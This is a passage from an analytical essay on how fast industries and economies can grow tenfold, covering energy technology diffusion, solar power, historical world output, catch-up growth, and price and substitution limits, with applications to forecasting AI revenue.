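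Getting a technology sooner does not guarantee that a country ends up using it more. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they use them. Cars show something similar among rich countries. By Wilson's account, car ownership per person took more than a century to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated ceiling in the United States, and less than 20 years in Japan. But Japan's ownership rate in the 1990s was about the same as America's in the 1930s. Fast early growth in a new market is poor evidence of a high ceiling.

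### Energy, where the sizes are enormous

Most diffusion studies measure the share of farmers or households that use a technology. Energy sources are better for judging the effect of size, because several have grown by many orders of magnitude to become a noticeable part of the world economy.

Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, proposed a rule for the growth of new energy technologies in *Nature* in 2009. As Shell (2009) summarised it, when things go well a new energy technology takes around 30 years to get from the first pilot plants to about 1% of the world's energy supply. It grows a thousandfold in that time, at an average of 26% a year, so each of the three tenfold steps takes the same time, about ten years. After that, Kramer and Haigh held, growth becomes linear, and the technology adds about the same amount every year until it settles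 at its final share of the market.

Once growth becomes linear, the next tenfold increase takes much longer. A source that supplies 1% of world energy and is growing at 26% a year adds about a quarter of a percentage point in a year. If it keeps adding only that much each year, it needs roughly 35 years to reach 10%. Growth slows partly because power stations and refineries last for decades. A new source can grow quickly while it only has to meet new demand or replace plants that are wearing out. After that, its owners must persuade somebody to scrap equipment that still works.

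Consumers worldwide spent nearly $10 trillion on energy in 2022, when prices were high, so Kramer and Haigh's 1% threshold comes to roughly $100 billion, in the middle of Erdil's range. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't imply that $100 billion is a natural limit for other industries, because the rule concerns a share of a particular market. If AI can eventually do most paid work, its market is several times larger than the market for energy, and under the same rule exponential growth could continue past $100 billion.

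Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, asked how a technology's final size relates to how long it takes to grow. They fitted logistic curves to eight technologies in the markets that adopted them first: oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent bulbs. For each, they compared the ceiling where growth levels off, adjusted for the size of the energy system at the time, with the number of years it took to grow from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher went with about 15 more years of growth, and this relationship accounted for 84% of the variation.

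Each early tenfold step on a logistic curve takes about the same time, but that time differs between technologies. If a technology takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 90%, its growth rate r is 0.22 per year and its early tenfold steps take about 10 years each. If the climb takes 50 years, r is 0.09 and the early steps take about 26 years each. On these curves, the technologies that became very large, cars above all, grew slowly from early on rather than growing quickly and then stalling.

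Eight points is a small sample, and Wilson and colleagues could include only technologies whose growth had slowed enough to estimate a ceiling, which excluded those still growing exponentially, such as solar power. They also counted all capacity ever installed, including equipment since scrapped, so a technology levels off in their data only when people stop building it. They mention a study by Höök and co-authors that found a sharper slowdown in coal, oil, gas, nuclear, biomass and hydropower, with growth rates inversely proportional to output. Taken literally, that is the *b* = 1 case, in which each tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the last.

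Studying countries separately provides more cases than studying the world as a whole. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues fitted S-curves to the growth of wind and solar in individual countries and measured the peak rates. At its peak, onshore wind typically gained 0.8 percentage points of a country's electricity supply per year, and solar gained 0.6. At a steady 0.6 points a year, solar would take 15 years to go from 1% to 10% of supply and another 150 to reach 100%.

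The sample was the 60 largest electricity markets. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own Breakthrough Institute summary, reports that most of the countries with steady growth were already past their peak rate. The fastest countries were small. Ireland reached 2.6% a year for wind and Chile 1.8% for solar, while Japan, the fastest large country for solar, reached about 1.1%. Small countries, like small firms, probably vary more, so some of this gap would appear even if size had no effect on average growth. The researchers expected latecomers to benefit from cheaper and better equipment but found no sign that they grew faster. They concluded that worse political and economic conditions had cancelled out the advantage.

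### Solar power has not slowed yet

World solar generation has grown more than a thousandfold since 2000, from about 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), according to long-run energy statistics. These earlier studies gave little reason to expect that growth.

| World solar generation | Approximate years | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 TWh | 2000 to 2008 | 8 years |
| 10 to 100 TWh | 2008 to 2012 | 4 years |
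| 100 to 1,000 TWh | 2012 to 2021 | 9 years |

The last step took about twice as long as the middle one but hardly longer than the first. The middle step was unusually quick because Germany, Italy and a few other countries were paying generous subsidies, so the longer last step doesn't by itself show that growth was getting harder. More recent figures show no slowdown. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts solar generation at 256 TWh in 2015, 1,333 TWh in 2022 and 2,778 TWh in 2025, which is growth of 26.6% a year over the first seven years and 27.7% a year over the next three. In 2025 solar grew by 30%, its fastest rate in eight years. At that rate a tenfold step takes just under nine years.

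Solar has also passed the threshold at which Kramer and Haigh expected growth to turn linear, but its growth has not turned linear. It supplies somewhat more than 1.5% of the world's primary energy counting the electricity directly, and over twice that counting the fuel a conventional power station would have burned to generate the same electricity.

The national peaks now look modest too. World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so solar's share rose from 6.9% in 2024 to 8.7%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. When Cherp and colleagues wrote, Chile was the only country in their sample where solar's share had grown that fast.

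Even so, solar cannot repeat its last tenfold step in the same way. The size of total electricity demand was irrelevant to its growth at 256 TWh, but is now the main question. Ten times solar's 2025 output is about 27,800 TWh, or 87% of all the electricity the world used that year. Growing that much would require solar to displace most other sources, or electricity to replace much of the fuel now burned directly for heating, transport and industry. Some of both is quite possible.

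Solar's record is also one of physical output, and revenue grew much more slowly. The price of panels fell by about 90% in the decade to 2020, so a thousandfold increase in electricity can come with a far smaller increase in the industry's revenue. Solar is therefore better evidence that output can keep growing than that revenue can.

### Several curves on top of one another

Solar power is easier to understand as a series of markets than as a single one. Satellites and remote telephone relays could use panels at almost any price. Subsidised rooftops came next, and then large plants in sunny places, which needed much cheaper panels. Batteries are now raising the limit on solar's growth by letting it supply the evening market too. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14% of that year's added solar output from midday to other hours, and over half in Chile and Australia.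 Battery costs fell by 45% that year.

Sales in each market follow their own S-curve, and total sales are the sum of these curves. Suppose the first version of a product can earn at most $10 billion a year. As its sales flatten, a better version comes out that suits ten times as much work, and later another with a market ten times larger again. Total sales can then grow roughly exponentially, rising tenfold at fairly even intervals, even though sales of each version level off.

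For that to continue, each new version must open a market about ten times as large as the last, and it must arrive before the previous one runs out. The first condition is easy to meet early on, when there are many larger markets. From $100 billion, the next two markets have to be worth $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year, and few are that large. Above $10 trillion only the world economy is left, so stacked curves can keep the tenfold steps steady for a long time, but not forever.

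Kokotajlo's bet ruled out improving the models, the most obvious way to raise the ceiling, because they were supposed to stay as they were in late 2023. New applications could still have opened new markets, but without better models the later markets would presumably have been smaller and harder to find.

Forecasters have begun to use stacked curves in earnest. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2021 study, found that many countries have "pulses" of growth. Additions peak and fall back, and then a new subsidy or rule change sets off another rise. Growth after the first pulse was similar or slower in Mexico, the United States, India and Japan, but faster in Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China. Some peaks that looked final in 2021 may just have been the end of a pulse.

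Jakhmola and colleagues built a forecasting model on this pattern. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, gave every country either a single or a double S-curve, and trained a statistical model to predict world growth from the early national figures. To test it, they gave it real data up to 2015 and compared its forecast for 2023 with those of two simpler methods.

| Forecast made with data to 2015 | Onshore wind's share of world electricity in 2023 | Solar's share |
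|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Single logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their model (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

Both simple methods did badly. The exponential curve did not account for the slowdown in percentage growth and predicted more than double solar's true share. The logistic curve fitted an early wobble as the start of a levelling-off and predicted less than a third of the true share. A 2015 forecast that solar was about to level off would have been proportionally further out than one that extended the exponential trend.

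The better model's forecast for solar may now be too low. Its median for 2030 is 12.3% of world electricity. Solar's share would reach that by rising only 0.7 percentage points a year from 2025, and it rose 1.8 points in 2025. If solar grows 30% a year until 2030 and electricity demand keeps growing as it did in 2025, solar's share will be about 28%, above the model's 95th percentile of 18%.

### Telling a higher ceiling from a late slowdown

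An industry may outgrow its expected limit for two broad reasons. Something may have raised the limit, in which case that may happen again. Or the limit may always have been higher than people thought, and growth will slow later than they expected. Total sales cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because one long S-curve can look much like two short ones in succession until the end.

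Sales broken down by use are more informative. If a new version has raised the ceiling, older uses should be levelling off while a newer one, with different customers or tasks, grows quickly from a small base. If the slowdown is only late, most growth will still come from the original uses, and new customers will look increasingly reluctant, spending less than earlier ones did, wanting discounts and costing more to win. The date of any new acceleration also helps, since a raised ceiling should follow an identifiable event, such as a better product, a large price cut or a change in the law.

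A falling percentage growth rate is, on its own, weak evidence about the ceiling, since large firms tend to grow more slowly than small ones anyway. A fall in the amount added each year is stronger evidence, because on a logistic curve that happens only past the halfway point. Even then, it matters what stopped the growth. Wilson describes how gas-fired power capacity levelled off in the late 1970s, most clearly in the United States, where regulations barred power companies from using gas because people thought it was running out. Growth resumed when conditions changed, which the curve that had fitted the plateau so well did not predict.

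A technology's adoption curve can flatten because the market is full or because supply is short, and prices can help to tell which. If demand is exhausted, sellers cut prices and equipment stands idle. If chips or electricity are short, prices rise and customers queue.

### How far AI has already spread

Generative AI, which writes text and code or makes pictures, spread among people much faster than personal computers or the internet did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about it since 2024. In August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 54.6% said they used it, up from 44.6% a year earlier. By their figures, adoption was about 20% for personal computers and 30% for the internet three years after the first mass-market version of each.

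The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is. A computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, while a chatbot is free to try and runs on devices people already own, and someone who asks it one question a month counts as a user. Still, the comparison shows that one part of AI's growth, the increase in the number of users, is nearly over in the United States, since a technology that more than half of adults use cannot gain ten times as many users there.

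Use at work has grown more slowly. In the same surveys, the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% to 37.4% in the year to August 2025. The share of all working hours spent using it rose faster, from 4.1% to 5.7% in nine months. Growth was already coming more from heavier use than from new users, as one would expect once the most eager people have adopted it.

Firms report less AI use than workers do. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms that said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in late 2023 to a little under 10% in the summer of 2025. These figures do not really conflict with those for workers, because workers often use AI before their employer has any policy on it, and the question left out uses such as drafting emails. The share jumped when the Bureau later asked about AI in any business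 function, but only because the new question covered more.

A firm that lets its staff use a chatbot is at roughly the stage of the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor. David's history suggests that the bigger change comes when firms reorganise their work, which takes much longer than signing up. If that is right, AI has a good deal of growth left even among its present users. Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using AI in 2025, which left room for roughly one more tenfold increase, to 57%.

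Hours of human attention limit the use of AI assistants, because a person has to operate them. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and many can run at once with nobody watching, so this limit does not apply to them. They are the most plausible source of a second growth curve on top of the first. Evidence for this would be fast-growing revenue from work that firms hand over completely, while ordinary chatbot subscriptions level off.

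## Whole economies: how long each tenfold increase took

Firms and technologies tend to grow more slowly as they fill their markets. The world economy has no larger market to grow into, yet for most of history it grew faster as it got bigger.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled figures for world population and income per person going back a million years. The table interpolates between his estimates to show roughly when total output passed each power of ten. Amounts are in 1990 dollars, which bought more than twice as much as today's, and are adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

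| Gross world product | Date reached | Time since the previous power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 90,000 BCE | |
| $10 billion | about 2200 BCE | about 88,000 years |
| $100 billion | about 780 CE | about 3,000 years |
| $1 trillion | 1856 | about 1,080 years |
| $10 trillion | 1964 | 108 years |
| $100 trillion | about 2030, if growth averages 3% a year from 2019 | about 66 years |

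Each tenfold increase took less time than the one before, so by that measure scaling got easier. The next will take longer unless growth picks up. At 3% a year, going from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion would take over a decade longer than the previous tenfold increase.

The same figures show that adding a fixed sum is much easier for a larger economy. The world took until 1964 to reach an output of $10 trillion a year, but it added the last $10 trillion before 2019 in under five years.

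Growth looks less easy if one counts inputs. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, output rose about 460-fold and population about 260-fold, so each tenfold increase in output required about eight times as many people. Between 1820 and 2019, output rose another hundredfold while population grew only sevenfold.

The early figures are very rough. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year, and only three population estimates cover the whole period before that date. He takes his margins of error from climate researchers, who put them at 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

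Errors of that size can move a date by centuries, because output grew very little in the first millennium. If output was a quarter higher than Roodman estimates, it passed $100 billion soon after 1 CE, and if it was a quarter lower, it did so around 1030. But no plausible correction would make the tenfold increases before 1800 as quick as the ones since.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for the acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If a farmer finds a better way to rotate crops, his neighbours can copy it without stopping him from using it. A larger population has more people who might discover something useful, and each discovery can benefit all of them.

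Kremer assumed that for most of history better technology soon led to more people. Higher yields allowed more children to survive, until income per person fell back to subsistence. The larger population then came up with ideas faster, which raised output and population again. On this theory the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, *a* sets the overall pace, and *b* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential and every tenfold step takes equally long. If *b* is positive, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. (In the earlier formula for slowing growth, size was raised to the power −*b*, so a positive *b* there had the opposite effect.)

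The time needed to grow from Y to 10Y is

(1 − 10^(−b)) / (abY^b)

Each tenfold increase in output multiplies Y^b by 10^b, so the next tenfold increase takes 10^(−b) times as long. With *b* = 0.5, each step takes 0.32 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the following ones take 32 years, 10 years, 3.2 years and so on, and infinitely many steps take a total of 146 years. The formula therefore implies infinite output at a definite date, which forecasters call a singularity.

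In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. The curve fitted two thousand years of data but began to fail within a decade of publication. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

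Kremer found better evidence than a fitted curve in several regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500, and they had. Eurasia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out.

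This test separates the effect of size from the effect of time, which a single data series for the whole world cannot do. But it has only five cases, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia also had most of the animals and many of the plants that people could easily domesticate.

### One curve or several jumps

Kremer's estimates of *b* for population were slightly above 1. Roodman thought Kremer's statistical method did not treat chance properly. A plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything built on that invention, so Roodman wrote a version of the equation in which random shocks arrive continuously and affect later growth. Using output since 10,000 BCE, he estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

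The finding that size speeds up growth holds up fairly well against errors in the ancient data. When Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, *b* rose to 0.62. When he divided by the same factors, it fell to 0.49.

The table compares the historical record with a curve that uses Roodman's fitted values and leaves out the shocks.

| Step | Fitted curve | Historical estimate |
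|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2,500 years | 3,000 years |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 700 years | 1,080 years |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 200 years | 108 years |
| $10 trillion to $100 trillion | 55 years | 66 years (projected) |

One formula with a constant *b* gives the length of every step to within a factor of two, over four orders of magnitude. The good match in the last row is partly luck, because the fitted curve is too low at the beginning of the step and much too high at the end, and these errors largely cancel. On the curve, growth is about 2.4% a year in 1964 and 7% in 2019, while actual growth averaged 5% in the 1960s and 3.6% in the 2010s.

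Roodman found the same problem with a formal test. If the shocks were independent, output would be high or low relative to the model's predictions in random order. Instead, it was increasingly high relative to them in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and became steadily lower relative to them from 1960 on. Both periods had lasting changes that the equation does not include.

If one extends the model anyway, output becomes infinite around 2047 in the median case. Roodman thought it more likely that the model leaves out something that starts to matter at high growth rates, such as the limited supply of energy and natural resources. In one of his simulations, where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero.

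Others think growth accelerated in a few large jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) described two million years of output as three phases of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each phase, and about a hundred times faster than in the phase before.

On this view, size makes no difference to the growth rate for two or three orders of magnitude at a time, and then a new way of producing things makes the next tenfold increases much faster. Output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so if the pattern held, the industrial phase would end sometime this century. World output now doubles about every twenty years. If it grew a hundred times faster, it would double about every ten weeks. The evidence for such a forecast is weak, as Hanson said, because there have been only two changes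 of phase to learn from.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, questioned whether the early data can support a smooth curve. Most population figures from before modern censuses are guesses, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He also pointed to radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains to track ancient populations. These suggest that farming set off separate surges in different regions at different times. Adding the regions together could make several local jumps look like one gradual acceleration.

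Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population before 1700 and got a range for *b* of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. In the discussion that followed *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected, fairly, that Garfinkel had mostly argued against *b* = 1, even though any value above zero implies acceleration. Garfinkel's range excludes Kremer's value but ends just below Roodman's 0.55, and Garfinkel put little weight on the regression because the data were so poor.

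Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a simpler argument that growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. The world economy grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the preceding ten thousand years, but by Roodman's figures it grew only about 50-fold, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period. However, Christiano noted that if output only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is close enough to 50-fold that errors in the estimates could account for the apparent acceleration.

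Neither side clearly won this argument. Garfinkel considered jumps at least about as plausible as a noisy smooth curve. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the record of accelerating growth in his own writing, called the smooth curve a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. The choice affects what to expect of the next tenfold step. On a smooth curve, a larger economy is itself a reason to expect faster growth. If growth comes in jumps, the next step will be quicker only if somebody finds a new source of growth, and past output doesn't show when that will happen.

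Some evidence also suggests that growth within a phase is slower than exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods in *Is Growth Additive*.

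If economies grew by constant amounts, each tenfold increase would take ten times as long as the one before, except when a rare improvement raised the amount added each year. But a straight line that can get steeper every century or two can fit almost any accelerating curve, so the distant past supports this model less strongly than recent decades do.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World growth was faster in the 1960s than in any decade since. It fell to about 3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, then recovered to between 3.5% and 4%, partly because of growth in China. The world economy grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019, which on Roodman's estimate of *b* should have more than doubled its growth rate.

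The most convincing explanation is that people stopped having larger families as they got richer. Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people. According to Roodman, average births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Economists explain this fall partly by education. When skills become more valuable, parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

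Fewer births account for a good part of the slowdown. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, annual output growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points and annual population growth by about 0.8. The rest of the slowdown came from output per person, whose annual growth fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. Some of that fall was probably also temporary, because Japan and much of Europe were growing unusually fast in the 1960s.

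The United States fits the theory less well. Its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew fairly steadily throughout, at about 1.7% a year. American firms could use ideas from abroad and a growing share of workers went into research, while each advance took more effort. These changes may have happened to offset one another, but a theory that depends on such a coincidence needs more evidence.

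Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If all inputs depend on output, growth normally either speeds up or dies away. So two centuries of steady growth needn't last, and they could be followed by either faster or slower growth.

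*The Great Inflection* is a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI could restart Kremer's loop. Besiroglu argued that human reproduction caps population growth at a few percent a year, whereas AI workers could multiply as fast as companies can build chips. If AI came to do most human tasks, he saw a 65% chance that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%. He said that machines had taken over one task after another for a century while American growth stayed near 2% per person. They disagreed largely about whether AI would replace nearly all labour quickly, since neither expected partial and gradual automation to restart the loop.

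### How England escaped its shortage of land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented change in the pace of economic growth, because English records of wages, rents and population go back to the Middle Ages. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, uses these records to estimate productivity.

Their method depends on how wages respond to population. With fixed land and unchanged technology, each extra worker adds less output, so wages fall when population rises. When plague killed a large part of the population in the fourteenth century, the survivors earned more, but wages fell again as the population recovered, so the increase did not reflect higher productivity. Productivity has improved only if wages are higher than they were at the same population in the past.

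Until 1600, wages in England rose only when population fell, so Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that productivity growth had been zero. Productivity growth was clearly positive from 1600 to 1800. Around 1800 it rose much more sharply, and wages increased more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

A large part of that last acceleration came from production depending less on land. If land has a weight of *θ* in production, doubling workers and equipment on the same land multiplies output by 2^(1−*θ*). With a weight of 0.5, output rises by 41%, so output per worker falls a lot. With a weight of 0.1, output rises by 87%, and output per worker hardly falls. An economy with a growing population can therefore speed up when land becomes less important, even if it gets no better at using its inputs.

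The evidence for such a change comes from wages and rents. England's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. Under medieval conditions, that growth would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but they held roughly steady. Growth in population and capital should also have made land scarcer and pushed up rents, but rents stayed nearly flat.

Coal is the most likely reason. Before steam power, most energy came from land, as firewood, food for workers and fodder for horses. A coal mine takes up very little land for the energy it yields. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster than others, but only after 1750. But coal can't explain the productivity growth that began in 1600, because it became important to the wider economy much later.

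England's growth rate seems to have depended on its escape from a scarce input, land, rather than on the size of its economy. A comparison with China supports this. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain only about a twentieth, but Britain industrialised first. The escape from land also explains why growth rose abruptly and later levelled off, since a country can stop depending on land only once. After that, its growth rate depends on something else, most obviously the supply of workers and new ideas.

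But size may have helped cause the escape. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose account Garfinkel cited, argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. The same inventions would not have been profitable in a poorer, more isolated country. And Kremer's theory concerns everyone who can exchange ideas, so Britain's small share of world output does not contradict it.

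The scarce-input argument is therefore strongest for the years after 1800. It doesn't explain why productivity began to rise two centuries earlier, while land was still a tight limit. Nor does it explain farming's much older effect on growth, since farming made people more dependent on land. Under this argument, one tenfold increase in output is of little use for forecasting the next unless the forecaster also knows which input is scarce and whether anyone has found a substitute.

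### Catching up from behind

A country can also grow quickly because other countries have already solved the problems it faces. Its firms can buy foreign machines, copy foreign methods and send engineers abroad to study. Chamon and Kremer (2009) describe a model by Robert Lucas in which poor countries grow faster while catching up because their knowledge depends partly on that of the leading economy. Economists call the most productive methods in use anywhere the technological frontier.

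Three countries' growth records help separate the effect of an economy's size from the effect of its distance from the frontier. The figures come from the World Bank and US national accounts, in constant mid-2010s dollars.

| Country | Period | Growth in yearly output | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1966 to 1990 | about $40 billion to $400 billion | 24 years |
| China | 1990 to 2014 | about $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 24 years |
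| United States | 1929 to 1996 | about $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 67 years |

China's economy started about 25 times as large as South Korea's, but both took the same time to grow tenfold. Both countries began with incomes per person of roughly a tenth of the American level or less. The United States grew through almost the same range of output as China, but it was at or near the frontier throughout and took nearly three times as long. In these cases, the time a tenfold increase took depended heavily on distance from the frontier and hardly at all on the size of the economy.

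China's official statistics may overstate its growth, but even Maddison's lower estimates show output rising nearly tenfold between 1978 and 2008. A more serious problem with using South Korea and China as examples is that they are famous because they succeeded. Many poor countries had just as much to copy and grew slowly, so being behind allows fast growth but doesn't make it likely.

These countries also sold much of what they made to richer customers abroad. South Korea was tiny compared with its export markets in 1966, but by 2014 China was one of the world's largest economies and could no longer expand its exports so easily. A large economy can grow as fast as a small one only while it still has enough to copy and enough demand for what it makes.

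World growth includes the growth of countries that are catching up with the frontier economies. As they get closer, world growth should slow unless the frontier economies start growing faster. Roodman gives 2.5% a year or less as a reasonable forecast on this view, although his long-run model points towards faster growth. At 2.5%, the next tenfold increase would take 93 years.

A country's fast growth seldom lasts long enough for its economy to grow tenfold. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers examined periods when income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median period lasted nine years, and growth afterwards was typically about 2%, close to the world average. A country's growth rate in one decade was a poor predictor of its rate in the next.

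This is the same regression toward the mean that slows companies after their best years. It affects small countries as well as large ones, so a slowdown after rapid growth is poor evidence that a country has become too big to grow quickly. China's rapid growth had already lasted far longer than is typical when Pritchett and Summers wrote, and they warned that it might drop suddenly. But official figures show a gradual decline, from over 7% in 2014 to about 5% in 2025.

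## Why a large sector meets limits that a small one does not

Like China's exporters, a growing industry eventually becomes a large part of the market it sells to. While it is small, it can grow tenfold with little effect on prices, because it uses only a tiny share of the world's steel and engineers and of its customers' budgets. Once it is large, its growth raises the prices of what it buys and lowers the price of what it sells.

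### Dearer inputs, cheaper output

Suppose an industry needs some material, and a 1% rise in the material's price increases supply by about 0.5% and reduces other buyers' use by about 0.5%. The table shows what happens when the industry starts using ten times as much.

| Industry's starting share of the material | Rise in the material's price | Increase in the industry's bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 10.1-fold |
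| 1% | 9% | 10.9-fold |
| 10% | 147% | 25-fold |

The first two tenfold steps barely affect the price, because the industry is not yet a major customer. In the third, the industry has to outbid other buyers, who cut their use by more than a third. The early steps therefore give little indication that the price will rise. The rise may be temporary, because high prices encourage people to build new mines and factories.

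The effect of a price fall on sales and revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If the quantity sold varies as p^(−*e*), where p is the price, then revenue, which is price times quantity, varies as p^(1−*e*). The next table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price.

| Elasticity of demand, *e* | Quantity sold | Revenue |
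|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |

Real output rises in every row, but in the last row the industry's revenue falls by two thirds. If a forecast says that an industry's output will grow a hundredfold, we therefore still need an estimate of *e* to predict its sales in dollars.

Small sellers usually face more elastic demand than whole industries do. A software company that halves its price can multiply its sales by taking customers from its rivals, but if all software companies halve their prices, sales rise only as far as customers want more software.

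For AI, the available estimates of elasticity are close to the dividing line of 1. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Their preliminary estimates of short-run elasticity were just above 1, and they took this to mean that price cuts alone would not raise total spending much. In a later version, Demirer and colleagues report that what they call the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A fall that large would only double revenue if elasticity were 1.1, but would increase it 32-fold if elasticity were 1.5.

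These are short-run figures, and customers usually respond more once they have had time to change how they work. Customers may also want more AI at any given price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how cheaper computing can lead firms to switch from simple queries to complex agents, which use far more computing for each job. Total spending can then rise even if demand for simple queries is inelastic.

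New products matter for a similar reason. If an industry keeps making more of the same thing, its customers will eventually have enough of it. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell imagined a medieval empire that could consume nothing but horses. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would give its people the living standard of a middle-class American today.

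Computing has grown enormously without earning a lasting increase in its share of income. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing, relative to the rest of the economy, fell faster than the amount of computing grew.

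### When some of the work stays slow

Computing has stayed a small part of the economy partly because it is useful only in combination with other inputs. For example, a hospital with unlimited computing power still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

The formula is simplest when the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of all costs become *A* times as productive, while the other tasks continue as before with the same workers and equipment. Output is then multiplied by

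1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*A*)

The same arithmetic applies to a journey. If a two-hour trip consists of an hour's walk to the station and an hour on the train, and the train becomes ten times faster, the trip still takes 66 minutes because the walk still takes an hour.

| Share of costs, *s* | *A* = 10 | *A* = 100 | *A* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
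| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

In the middle row, the first tenfold improvement raises output by 82% and the second by only another 9%. Anything that is needed, hard to replace and slow to expand can limit output in the same way as the slow tasks. Land did this in medieval England.

Revenue from the improved tasks also falls. With *s* at 0.5, a tenfold improvement makes these tasks so cheap that their share of all spending drops from 50% to 9%. Total output rises, but the improved sector's revenue falls by about two thirds after adjusting for inflation. AI could therefore become vastly better at a fixed set of tasks without approaching $10 trillion in revenue. To reach that, it would have to keep taking over new tasks.

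The result is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ. When productivity on the improved tasks is unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). With *s* at 0.9, output rises 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3, tenfold if it is 0.5 and 215-fold if it is 0.7. If σ were 1 or above, perfectly automating even a small set of tasks would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think that σ is below 1 for broad groups of tasks.

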